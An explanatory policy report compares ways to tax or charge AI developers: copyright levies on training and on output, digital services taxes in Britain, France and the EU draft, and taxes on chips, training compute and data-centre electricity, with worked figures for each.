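In a wider dispute over the effects of levies, consultants hired by opposing sides reached different conclusions. Oxera's *Is there a case for copyright levies* (2011), commissioned by Nokia, called levies a crude tool and reported that in some countries they reached 5 to 10 percent of a device's retail price or more. Rights holders' organisations then hired the consultancy Compass Lexecon, which found that abolishing levies would hurt creators, manufacturers and consumers, according to IMPALA's *Private Copying Remuneration* (2012).

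This evidence suggests that companies that set one price for a whole continent often keep it when a single country adds a charge. A developer that sells tokens at one price worldwide would be in a similar position if one European country introduced an AI levy. An EU-wide levy would give it more reason to change its European prices.

### Charging for training

EU copyright law already has an exception that AI developers rely on, but it does not provide for compensation. Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website.

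Scholars disagree about how much of AI training the mining exception covers. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by academic specialists, concludes that the exception covers some steps in training a model but not generating text or images afterwards. It asks the European Commission to find a way to pay authors and performers, possibly through a right to remuneration. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) went further in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026). Its draft resolution asks governments to state that mining exceptions don't apply to AI training, and to base payment on an independent valuation where rights holders cannot access the data.

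The closest equivalent to the old levy would keep the copyright exception and add the compensation it lacks. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, proposes a collective payment tied to model training. It argues that licensing could not cover most of the content in a training set, because deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rights holders.

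India has considered a stricter version. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that would give developers a mandatory blanket licence to train on any work they can lawfully access, which rights holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, to a single central body that would distribute the money. The department issued the paper for public consultation, and it has no legal force.

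A charge on training has a weakness in Europe, because few of the leading models come from there. A developer that trains in the United States can argue that European copyright law never applied to the copies it made there. The European Parliament and many member states want to apply EU law to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, but the courts have not settled whether the law allows this.

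### Charging for output

Other proposals charge for what models produce. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, made an early one in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). Because AI systems may replace human writers, illustrators and composers, he proposes using copyright law to impose a levy on systems that do so. Collecting societies would have to administer it, and the money would support social and cultural funds for human authors.

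This output levy is modelled on the payment that radio stations and bars already owe for playing commercial records. It would apply to any system that can, in general, replace human work, so nobody would need to prove that a particular article or song was used to train a model, or that a particular commission went to a machine. In journalism, both AI companies and publishers that use AI to write articles would pay it. Including publishers matters because they usually hold the copyright in their journalists' work, and could spend the money they receive for AI training on that work to automate the journalists' jobs. The levy would also make AI-written articles slightly more expensive relative to those written by journalists.

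Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, proposes a flat-rate levy on companies that provide or operate AI services. Heise online's *Legal scholars* reports that he would also pay creators whose works no developer has used for training, because AI-generated content competes with them just as much. His other reasons are that democracy needs journalists and that models trained on too little new human work will get worse.

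Germany's government has proposed that developers pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human works. The proposal is in its response to the Commission's consultation on copyright, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November 2026. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, who had said earlier that month that payment should not depend on whether a work is recognisable in the output. She argued that EU law governs content generated in the EU wherever the developer trained the model. Charging for output avoids the dispute over foreign training and the need to prove that a given book was in the training data.

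*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes two tracks in the German plan. Rights holders who permit training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The plan does not yet specify how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

A general-purpose chatbot writes poems and news summaries, but also computer code, meeting notes and replies to complaints. Charging only for output that competes with authors would require sorting an enormous number of answers by purpose. Charging for everything is easier, but then a company that uses a model to check invoices helps to pay novelists. The levy on business devices in Padawan was unlawful because of the same fault. If a tenth of a model's revenue came from work that competes with authors, a levy of 1.5 percent on all its revenue would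 equal 15 percent on that tenth.

### Mistral's fund

In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, proposed a levy in the *Financial Times*. Every company that commercially offers or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, would pay a percentage of its revenue into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors. In exchange, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. Licensing would continue for uses beyond training.

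ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* points out that Mensch's article gives no rate. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports one of around 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue.

At those rates the fund would be small. If, for illustration, a quarter of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from Europe, a levy of 1.5 percent would have collected about $125 million and a levy of 1 percent about $83 million. To match the €1 billion that levies on phones, printers and other devices raise each year, annual AI revenue in Europe would have to reach between €67 billion and €100 billion.

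The legal protection might be worth more to developers than the levy would cost them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by American authors over pirated copies of their books. That is roughly three times what a 1.5 percent levy on its worldwide sales would have raised in nine months. The comparison is imperfect because Mensch's shield concerns material openly available online, while the settlement concerned pirate libraries. The Court of Justice has refused to let private-copying levies cover copies from unlawful sources, and an AI levy would presumably need a similar limit.

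| Proposal | Charge on | Money goes to | Requires creators to give up refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's working paper | Developers' revenue | Rights holders, through one central body | Yes |
| Senftleben | AI that can replace human works | Social and cultural funds for authors | No |
| Drexl | AI services, at a flat rate | Authors and creators, whether or not models used their work | No |
| German government | Competing output generated in the EU | Rights holders, on two tracks | No |
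| Mistral | Revenue in Europe | A central cultural fund | Yes, for material openly available online |

### How far EU legislation has got

The European Parliament set out its position on 10 March 2026 in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution that indicates what members would vote for. Parliament asks for a new legal framework because it considers current copyright law inadequate for AI licensing. It wants fair and proportionate payment through licences that collecting societies negotiate sector by sector and that rights holders join voluntarily. It also wants courts to presume that a developer used protected works if the developer does not disclose its training data.

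Paragraph 21 of the resolution opposes any framework, including a levy like Mistral's, in which developers obtain a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. It also asks the Commission to look for an immediate way to pay for past uses, where no licensing market yet exists. Another passage, closer to an output levy, asks the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets from which they demonstrably divert traffic and revenue.

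Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and it is still collecting views. After a first call for evidence, it opened a consultation on 29 September 2026 with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). On 20 November, 15 member states, including Germany, France, Poland and Spain, asked for a legislative proposal as soon as possible (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). Even a quick proposal would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, so an EU copyright levy on AI is unlikely to collect money for several years.

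### Losing the right to refuse

Creators' organisations object more to what developers want in return for a levy than to being paid by levy. The European Grouping of Societies of Authors and Composers (GESAC), whose members represent more than 1.2 million creators, told the Commission in June that it wants enforceable rights and licences, with no new exceptions. It also wants to extend authors' existing rights to AI output, so that developers, broadcasters and digital platforms all pay for it (GESAC, 2026).

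Much of the argument is about bargaining power. Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth €10 million to a developer. If the newspaper can refuse to license it, it can ask for a good part of that sum. Under a blanket licence, the developer pays the same percentage of revenue whether or not it copies the archive, so the newspaper can't negotiate a separate price. The Parliament likewise insists that rights holders stay free to decide whether to license their works and at what rate. Some authors also object to helping train a competitor at any price, and no levy can compensate them for being forced to do so.

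Defenders of levies reply that the right to refuse already protects very few people. The Parliament itself says the current opt-outs are often impractical. Mensch argues that copyrighted works keep spreading online even when their owners reserve their rights. An individual novelist's refusal has almost no effect on a developer, because one book is a tiny part of a training set. GESAC acknowledges that the few existing licences are concentrated among major rights holders and global AI companies, and that European authors and composers receive nothing from them. A refusal today also cannot remove a book from a model that a company has already trained.

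Collective licensing partly answers this, since a society that represents a whole country's songwriters can make a refusal expensive. It works only if developers negotiate, which is why GESAC and the Parliament both want the presumption of use. Levies have another advantage that creators' groups rarely emphasise. Authors often sign away their exclusive rights to a publisher or producer, along with the licence fees, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that they cannot waive their right to compensation for private copying. A well-designed levy could therefore reach writers whom a licensing deal would miss.

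The objection that copyright holders lose the ability to refuse is strong against India's and Mistral's designs, which offer developers blanket permission to train in return for payment, but weak against an output levy, which can leave the rules on training unchanged.

### What counts as harm

The old levy rests on the premise that private copying is impossible to license, which the European Commission included in its 2006 definition (quoted in Kretschmer 2012). That premise holds for the millions of blogs, photographs and forum posts in a training set, but not for the works of large publishers and record companies, which can license their catalogues and sometimes do.

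The idea of compensating for harm fits AI training even less well. Copying an album for a friend may replace a sale. When a developer copies an album to train a model, the musician loses a possible licence fee, and the larger loss comes later, if people listen to generated music instead. The European Copyright Society points out that competition from AI output is legally irrelevant to whether the training exception applies. Compensation for the training copy alone might therefore be modest. Compensating musicians for income lost to generated music would need a levy on output, which Drexl defends because AI displaces human works without copying them.

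GESAC cites forecasts that those losses could reach 27 percent of music creators' revenue in Germany and France and 28 percent in Spain by 2028, and 28 percent in Denmark by 2030. Collecting societies commissioned or published the underlying studies. Any harm-based tariff would have to start from forecasts like these, and the history of the smartphone tariffs suggests that its level would depend heavily on bargaining.

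Once payment is based on lost income, it is hard to explain why only creators should receive it. A translator and a call-centre worker may both lose work to the same model. The translator might qualify for payment, but the call-centre worker has no copyright in what she said on the phone. Programmers' code helped to train the models that now write code, but EU law normally gives the economic rights in an employee's program to the employer, so a copyright levy would normally pay the software company instead of the programmer.

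Drexl's appeal to democracy does distinguish journalists from call-centre workers, but it supports funding journalism as a public good, regardless of who has suffered a loss. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used open licences, goes further in *Key Issues* (2026). It suggests a levy for a general fund to support the open information ecosystem, with no right to remuneration attached. Such a fund could help an online encyclopedia or public archive that has no copyright claim.

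Linking the levy to harm also limits how much of AI's gains it can share. If a developer's profits grew tenfold while authors' losses stayed the same, compensation under the Padawan principle would stay the same too. Mistral's levy would grow with revenue, but only because it is a percentage of sales, not tied to harm, that funds a purpose legislators have chosen. A government doesn't particularly need copyright law to do that, and several European countries already take a percentage of large digital companies' sales for their general budgets.

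## Digital services taxes

Under the usual international rules, a country can tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a physical presence there. But a search company can sell a lot of advertising in a country where it has hardly any staff. A digital services tax (DST) avoids this limit by taxing sales instead of profit and counting them where the users are. Most governments that charge one describe it as a stopgap until countries agree on new rules for dividing up profits, and those talks have gone on for years.

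### The British tax

Britain's digital services tax, in force since April 2020, takes 2 percent of the revenue that three kinds of service earn from British users: social media, search engines and online marketplaces. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) explains that only the service's own income counts. If a shopper in Leeds buys a £100 lamp through a marketplace that charges the seller a £15 fee, the marketplace owes 2 percent of the £15, which is 30 pence. A retailer that sells its own lamps on its own website owes nothing. The research group TaxWatch points out that the tax also does not cover streaming and cloud services.

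A company pays the tax only if it earns more than £500 million worldwide from the three kinds of service and more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million is exempt, so a search engine with £225 million of British revenue pays 2 percent of £200 million, or £4 million. Without the exemption, a company that crossed the £25 million threshold by a pound would owe £500,000.

Companies decide which revenue is British using the information they already hold about where their users live, and the law lets them make reasonable estimates. If a marketplace's buyer and seller live in different countries that both have a DST, Britain halves its charge. If the seller of the lamp were in France, the marketplace would owe Britain 15 pence.

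The law also has a safe harbour for services that make little profit. Instead of paying 2 percent, a company may choose a rate equal to 80 percent of its operating margin on the service, which is lower when the margin is below 2.5 percent. Under this option, a marketplace with a 1 percent margin would pay 0.8 percent, and one that makes a loss would pay nothing.

The tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, more than the £275 million the Treasury had forecast. In 2025–26 it raised £944 million, 17 percent more than a year earlier (Bloomberg Tax, *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026). At a rate of 2 percent, that implies taxable sales of about £47 billion. Only 32 companies paid, up from 28 the year before (Bloomberg Tax, *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises*, 2026), although the tax authority had first listed 101 groups that might owe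 it. Five groups supplied about 90 percent of the money in the first year, according to the National Audit Office.

The UK's digital services tax (DST) has been cheap to collect. The tax authority spent £6.3 million on setting it up and has found no avoidance or fraud. The UK government attributes this partly to the tax being charged on revenue, which a company cannot reduce by inflating its costs. Because it is charged on revenue, the tax also reaches companies that move their profits abroad. Lacey (2026), writing for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, says in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* that many of the companies pay more DST than UK corporation tax.

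### The French tax

France passed its DST in 2019, with a rate of 3 percent and thresholds of €750 million in worldwide revenue from the taxed services and €25 million in France. Unlike the British tax, which lists kinds of service, it lists kinds of income. These are fees for connecting users with each other, such as marketplace fees, and income from targeted advertising and from selling user data for that purpose. A large enough company therefore owes the tax on targeted advertising in a weather app in France but not in Britain, where a weather app is not one of the three taxed services.

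French law also assigns revenue differently. A company multiplies its worldwide revenue from the taxed service by the French share of its users or transactions. An advertising business with €10 billion of worldwide revenue that shows 4 percent of its advertisements to people in France is treated as earning €400 million there, and owes €12 million at the 3 percent rate. The company doesn't have to trace each sale, but the method overstates French revenue if advertisements there sell for less than average and understates it if they sell for more. France has no safe harbour for companies with low margins.

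French ministers expected about 30 groups to pay. The tax raised about €756 million in 2024, according to French budget figures. For 2025, Wham (2026), in *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, gives $875 million. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents Amazon, Google and Meta among others and opposes these taxes. (Its figures need some care. In April 2026 CCIA (2026) said that Britain's latest receipts were nearly 10 percent above France's $866 million, which is true only if one compares pounds with dollars. In the same currency the gap was about 50 percent.)

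### The EU draft

The European Commission proposed an EU-wide DST in 2018, but member states never agreed on it. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, revived the plan in his draft of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Large companies would pay 3 percent of their annual net sales from online advertising, from connecting users with each other (for example, by running a marketplace) and from user data, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). The tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million of turnover worldwide and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU. The tax base is close to that of France's DST.

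Revenue from the proposed 3 percent EU digital services tax would go to the EU budget instead of national treasuries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). The tax would come on top of the national taxes in France, Italy and Spain, so a company selling advertisements in France could owe a total of 6 percent on the same revenue. Stanciuc also reports that the Commission estimated in an internal document that the tax would raise €5.9 billion a year, which corresponds to about €197 billion of taxable sales.

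Danuše Nerudová, a member of the European Parliament, has given a much larger figure for the levy the Parliament wants, up to €25 billion a year, according to Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually for next budget* (2026). Raising that much at a rate of 3 percent would require more than €830 billion of taxable sales, so the Parliament's version must have a much wider base, a higher rate, or both.

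Costa's plan drops an earlier Commission idea called CORE, a flat annual payment by every company above a certain size. Rudl (2026), in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, attributes its removal to strong opposition, including from the German government. CORE would probably have applied to any AI developer with large sales through a European subsidiary, whatever it sold, while whether the replacement applies depends on the kind of sale.

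EU leaders met in Brussels on 26 November but reached no agreement. Costa closed the summit shortly after midnight and cancelled the second day, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that positions on the budget were still far apart (ZDFheute's *EU-Sondergipfel abgebrochen* (2026)). They disagreed mainly about the size of the budget. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said afterwards that the digital tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)). Germany, which used to resist the idea for fear of American tariffs, seems to have softened its position, though a government spokeswoman told Rudl only that it was examining the proposal with an open mind. Sweden's Europe minister was sceptical of new taxes in general.

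A budget deal would not by itself create the tax. Under the draft, the EU institutions would start work on a directive and agree on it in 2027 if possible. Tax directives need the consent of all 27 member states, which the 2018 proposal failed to get.

### Who paid

Several platforms announced that they would pass the taxes on. Amazon raised its fees by 3 percent for sellers on its French site in October 2019 and by 2 percent for its British sellers in September 2020. The increases applied to the fee itself, so a French commission of 15 percent became 15.45 percent. Apple told app developers in September 2020 that App Store prices would stay the same in Britain, France and Italy, but that their payouts would shrink to reflect the new taxes. Google added a separate line for the taxes to advertisers' bills, starting with Britain and Austria in November 2020.

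| Country | DST rate | Google's surcharge when introduced | Receipts in 2025, according to CCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | 2% | $1,250 million |
| France | 3% | 2% | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | 2% | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | 2% | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | 5% | $155 million |

(The receipts add up to about $3.5 billion, slightly less than the $3.6 billion that Wham gives as the total.)

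On paper, Amazon's sellers bore the whole tax, and Google's advertisers bore all of it in Britain and Austria and about two thirds in France, Italy and Spain. But a surcharge doesn't show who actually bears the tax, particularly for Google, which sells advertisements by auction. A shoe shop that will pay at most £1.02 for a click bids £1.02 when there is no surcharge. Once Google adds 2 percent, the shop can bid £1.00 and still pay £1.02. If all advertisers do this, they pay the same total as before and Google receives about 2 percent less. The number of advertising places on a results page is more or less fixed, and sellers who can't change how much they sell tend to bear a tax. Advertisers who don't lower their bids, for example because they overlook the surcharge, do pay it.

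Amazon publishes its fees, so the effect on sellers is easier to trace. A seller in Britain had to pay the extra 30 pence on a £100 lamp, raise the price or leave Amazon. It is almost impossible to tell from the data whether shoppers then paid the tax, because it is only 0.3 percent of the lamp's price, and marketplace prices move by more than that in an ordinary week.

The best-known estimate of who bears the cost of a DST is a forecast that CCIA commissioned from the French firm Taj, part of Deloitte, before the French tax existed. The 2019 study predicted that consumers would bear 55 percent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large internet companies 5 percent. These figures follow from assumptions about how platforms set their prices. Evidence from share prices suggests that the companies bear more. Daniel Klein, Christopher Ludwig and Christoph Spengel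 found that the shares of affected digital companies did about 0.7 percent worse than expected when the European Commission published its 2018 proposals. Investors had little reason to sell if they thought customers would pay the whole tax. However, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data had broken a few days earlier, and the Commission's package also contained a second, permanent reform of profit taxes, so the DST can explain only part of the fall.

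The official British evidence is limited. The UK government acknowledges that some groups raised their prices to pass on part of the cost, but it has no data suggesting a significant effect on online advertising as a whole. That market grew by 41 percent in 2021, to £23.5 billion, and passed £35 billion in 2024. This growth proves little, as the government concedes, because a market can grow quickly while its customers pay 2 percent more than they otherwise would.

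The industry's claims about who bears these taxes partly conflict. Daniel Friedlaender, the head of CCIA Europe, told EU leaders that national taxes end up with "European sellers, app developers, and advertisers", while CCIA's Washington office says that the taxes cost American companies more than $13 billion between 2020 and 2025. Both can be partly true, but any part of the tax that Amazon passes on to sellers is not borne by its shareholders.

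AI developers resemble Amazon more than Google in this respect. They mostly sell at list prices, by subscription or by the token, and could add a DST charge to their bills as easily as Amazon raised its fees. Their largest customers negotiate their prices and could probably resist the charge better than small marketplace sellers could.

### AI products under the existing definitions

Lawmakers wrote digital services taxes for search, social media and marketplaces, and most of what AI developers sell is none of these. Whether an AI developer's revenue is taxable depends on the product, and sometimes differs between Britain's tax and the EU draft.

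The EU draft would not tax a monthly chatbot subscription, because the subscriber pays for answers, not for advertising or an introduction to another user. In Britain, the tax treatment depends on whether a chatbot is a search engine. Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they used, and people ask them questions that they once typed into Google. But chatbots also write letters and computer code, which no search engine did in 2020. If the tax authority or a court classed a chatbot as a search engine, the British tax would apply to subscriptions too, because it covers the service's revenue and not only its advertising. The developer might then have to estimate how much of its income came from searching, which is difficult when the same subscriber asks for a recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet.

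Neither tax covers the sale of model access to businesses, which is the largest gap. A bank that pays by the token to have a model read its contracts is buying something close to a cloud service, which the British tax leaves out, and no item on the EU list fits it. About four fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use.

The EU draft covers online advertising wherever it appears, including inside a chatbot. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Under the draft, a developer that brought such advertisements to Europe would owe 3 percent of that income once its digital revenue in the EU passed €50 million and its total turnover, from any source, passed €750 million. In Britain, the treatment of these advertisements again depends on whether a chatbot is a search engine. If it isn't, the digital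 services tax doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to advertisements on a weather app.

Google now puts AI-written answers at the top of many search results and earns money from the advertisements around them. Britain's digital services tax and the EU's draft tax both cover this income, the first because it comes from a search engine and the second because it comes from advertising. The EU draft would not tax subscription income from a chatbot that gives the same answer. It would therefore favour subscriptions over free services with advertisements, an odd result that seems unintended.

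| Product | British DST (2%) | EU draft (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | No |
| Model access sold to businesses | No | No |
| Advertising inside a chatbot | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Yes |
| Advertising beside AI answers in a search engine | Yes | Yes |
| Commission on purchases made through a chatbot | Probably, if it works as a marketplace | Probably, as intermediation |

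Bundling makes it even harder to separate taxed services from untaxed ones. The social network X sells subscriptions that include the chatbot Grok. Britain's digital services tax covers social media, so at least part of the subscription price is taxable there, but revenue from Grok sold separately may not be.

The third item on the EU list, income from user data, would be hard to apply to developers that use conversations with their customers to improve their models. In the 2018 proposal, this meant income from passing on data about users for payment, but a developer that trains on conversations keeps the data and sells the model. A court could conceivably read the words more broadly, but there is no sensible way to work out how much of a subscription pays for what the model learned from other people's chats.

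The definitions would exclude most of the revenue of a hypothetical developer that earns €1 billion in the EU, with €500 million from subscriptions, €400 million from business access and €100 million from advertising. The EU draft would collect €3 million from this developer, while a 3 percent tax on all its EU revenue would collect €30 million.

### Rewriting the tax for AI

A DST for AI would first need a new taxed activity, such as providing access to an AI model for payment. The definition would be difficult to draft for products in which AI is only one part. The maker of a word processor that includes a writing assistant, for example, would have to declare some share of the price as AI revenue. Since the maker sets the price of both parts, it could make that share small.

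A second difficulty is double taxation along the supply chain, which the UK government mentions as a risk of its existing tax. Say a developer sells model access for €40 to a company that builds a legal assistant and sells it for €100. At a 3 percent rate, if both companies are above the thresholds, they owe €1.20 and €3.00, together 4.2 percent of the final price. A developer that built its own legal assistant and sold it for €100 would owe only €3.00, so the tax would give developers a reason to buy the companies that build on their models.

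Letting each company deduct the tax its suppliers have paid would remove the problem and make the DST closely resemble a value-added tax. Exempting sales to businesses would also remove it, but the tax would raise much less. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe (the same illustrative share as for Mistral's fund), a 3 percent tax on all its European revenue would have raised about $249 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $50 million if business customers were exempt.

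The tax would also need a new rule for assigning revenue to countries. With a chatbot, the user and the customer are the same person, and the developer usually knows roughly where she is. But a business that buys access may serve users in other countries. A German insurer, for example, may buy tokens to answer questions from policyholders in Poland, and the developer sees only the insurer's account. Assigning the revenue by the insurer's location is practical, but a multinational can buy through a subsidiary in a country without the tax. Assigning it by the policyholders' location follows the logic of a DST more closely, but the developer doesn't have that information and, for privacy reasons, probably shouldn't.

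Extending a DST to AI models would also require a different justification. The British government defends its tax by arguing that search engines, social networks and marketplaces draw value from their users' activity. That argument has some force for social networks, which are worthless without members. But a model that reads contracts for a bank would be just as good if the bank had never signed up. Supporters of a DST on model access would do better to defend it as a claim by the customers' country to part of the profits.

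### Revenue taxes on loss-making developers

A revenue tax burdens low-margin companies most unless the law makes an exception for them. For €100 of taxable sales, the table compares the British tax, which has a low-margin option, with a 3 percent tax that has none.

| Operating profit before the tax | British tax | 3% tax without relief | 3% tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | €2.00 | €3.00 | 10% |
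| €10 | €2.00 | €3.00 | 30% |
| €2.50 | €2.00 | €3.00 | 120% |
| €1 | €0.80 | €3.00 | 300% |
| Loss of €3 | 0 | €3.00 | No profit; the loss doubles |

Anthropic, with an operating margin of about −3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, belongs in the last row. Deducting the DST from taxable profit, which companies can usually do in Britain, widens the gap between profitable and unprofitable companies. With corporation tax at 25 percent, a profitable company that pays £100 of DST saves £25 in corporation tax, so the DST costs it £75. A company without taxable profit saves nothing that year. It can carry the loss forward, but it gets the saving only years later, if it survives long enough to make a profit.

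The British low-margin option would be the natural remedy, but what AI developers owed would depend on which costs it counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its customers. If the law counted only those costs, the company's margin would be 85 percent and it would owe the full rate. If the law also counted research, training, staff and other costs, the margin would be about −4 percent and it would owe nothing. There is a decent argument for counting training, since a model must be trained before it can be sold. But a developer's training spending this year is mostly for next year's model, so if training counted, a developer could keep its British tax at zero for as long as it kept growing.

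The option also removes some of the advantages of a revenue tax. Once costs count, companies have a reason to assign more of them to the taxed service, and tax inspectors have to check them. This has hardly mattered in Britain, because the companies that pay most of the tax are far too profitable to use the option. In 2026, the AI developers with the most revenue would be the first to apply for it.

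## Taxes on chips, computing power and tokens

Digital services taxes leave out most of what AI developers sell, so several politicians and economists want to tax AI use. A compute tax applies to AI computing power, which a government can measure in chips, calculations or electricity. A token tax applies to the use of a model and is either a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the customer's token bill. A company owes either tax even if it makes a loss, as it would a revenue levy.

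| What the law counts | Who has the figures | Who pays the government | Easiest ways to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and customs offices | Buyers, importers or exporters | Buy chips just outside the legal definition; rent chips abroad |
| Calculations used in training | The developer and its cloud provider | The developer | Use less precise arithmetic; train abroad |
| Data-centre electricity | The power company | The data centre's operator | Buy more efficient chips; build elsewhere |
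| Tokens sold | The developer | The developer | Redefine the token |
| The token bill in money | The developer and its customers | The developer or the customer | Sell AI as part of another product; run an open-weight model |

### Chips

Chips are easier to count than computing power or tokens, because a few companies sell nearly all advanced AI chips and their invoices record every sale. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, runs continuously for five years and brings in $3.00 of sales an hour. A 10 percent tax on the purchase would be $4,000, or about 9 cents for each hour of the chip's life, the same as a 3 percent levy on its sales. But the buyer pays the purchase tax before the chip has earned anything, and doesn't get it back if there turn out to be no customers.

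A chip tax also doesn't apply to chips already in use. If the tax leads companies to buy fewer new chips, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive to rent, and the owners of the old chips earn more without having paid the tax on them. In 2026 those owners are mostly the big cloud companies, so the tax would enrich some of the firms whose gains it is supposed to share.

The law must also define an AI chip. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China in 2022, NVIDIA designed two models, the A800 and H800, to fall just inside the limits. A tax that began at a certain level of performance would give chipmakers the same incentive to design chips just below it.

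Most American states could tax chips through their existing general sales tax, but many waive it for data centres. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes one of the most generous exemptions. An operator that invests at least $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs pays no sales tax on servers, software, chillers or backup generators. Operators bought $33.2 billion of equipment and software under this rule in the 2025 fiscal year. At Virginia's basic sales tax rate of 5.3 percent, the tax on those purchases would have been about $1.8 billion. State auditors estimated that Virginia recovers about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of tax it gives up this way.

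The federal government subsidises the same purchases through bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. A July 2026 bill led by Senator Mark Warner and a draft from Senator Ron Wyden would both end bonus depreciation for data centres, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and simple taxes, objects that the tax code should treat all business investment alike and tax the resulting profits. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that blocking data centres would send them abroad. But he too wants to abolish the industry's subsidies, and predicts that companies would build most of the data centres anyway.

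The US government has also taken a cut of chip sales to China. In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their Chinese revenue from certain weaker chips in return for export licences. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let NVIDIA sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for a cut of 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government charged the 25 percent as an import tariff on chips that enter the United States from Taiwan for inspection on their way to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so AI developers in the United States do not pay it. The tariff is better understood as a fee for an export permit, and it raises money only if China lets its companies buy the chips.

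### Calculations used in training

Computer scientists measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act already uses this unit, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A government could therefore tax a quantity that developers already have to estimate, and check the estimate against the records of the cloud provider that rented out the machines.

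A training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $83 million at $3.00 an hour. A tax of 10 cents per 10¹⁸ operations would add $10 million, or 12 percent. The developer would owe the same amount however many customers the model later attracted. The tax would therefore give the developer little reason to raise its price per token, but it would fall hardest on developers whose models fail.

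Developers can also change the operation count, for example by training a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation), which takes far fewer operations. Chips perform roughly twice as many calculations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so the law would have to decide whether an 8-bit calculation counts in full. It would also have to separate training from use, a distinction that is increasingly artificial because developers have their models generate text and then train on it.

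Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on operations would be easier to audit than a token tax, but they consider operations a poor measure of the work AI replaces. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then improves the model so that the same tokens take half as many operations. The tax on operations falls by half, although the website is worth as much as before, while the token tax stays the same.

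The example supports a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the token bill. If competition forces the developer to pass its savings on to customers, the bill halves and so does the tax. The developer would keep paying the same amount only if it had enough market power to hold its price, and the tax would then come out of a wider profit margin.

### Data-centre electricity

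Virginia, which has more data centres than any other place in the Western Hemisphere, began taxing the electricity they use on 1 July 2026. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until the tax expires on 30 June 2028. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry had long protected its tax breaks by threatening to leave, but this threat deterred lawmakers less now that other states were considering restrictions of their own, or even bans on new construction.

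Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the power company measures a data centre's electricity use and adds the tax to its monthly bill as a separate line, and the State Corporation Commission collects the money. If one company owns the building and another runs the servers, the one responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. Operators must also report any electricity they generate for themselves, such as from gas turbines, and pay the same rate on it. An AI developer that rents machines in Virginia owes nothing directly, but its contract determines whether the operator can add the tax to the rent.

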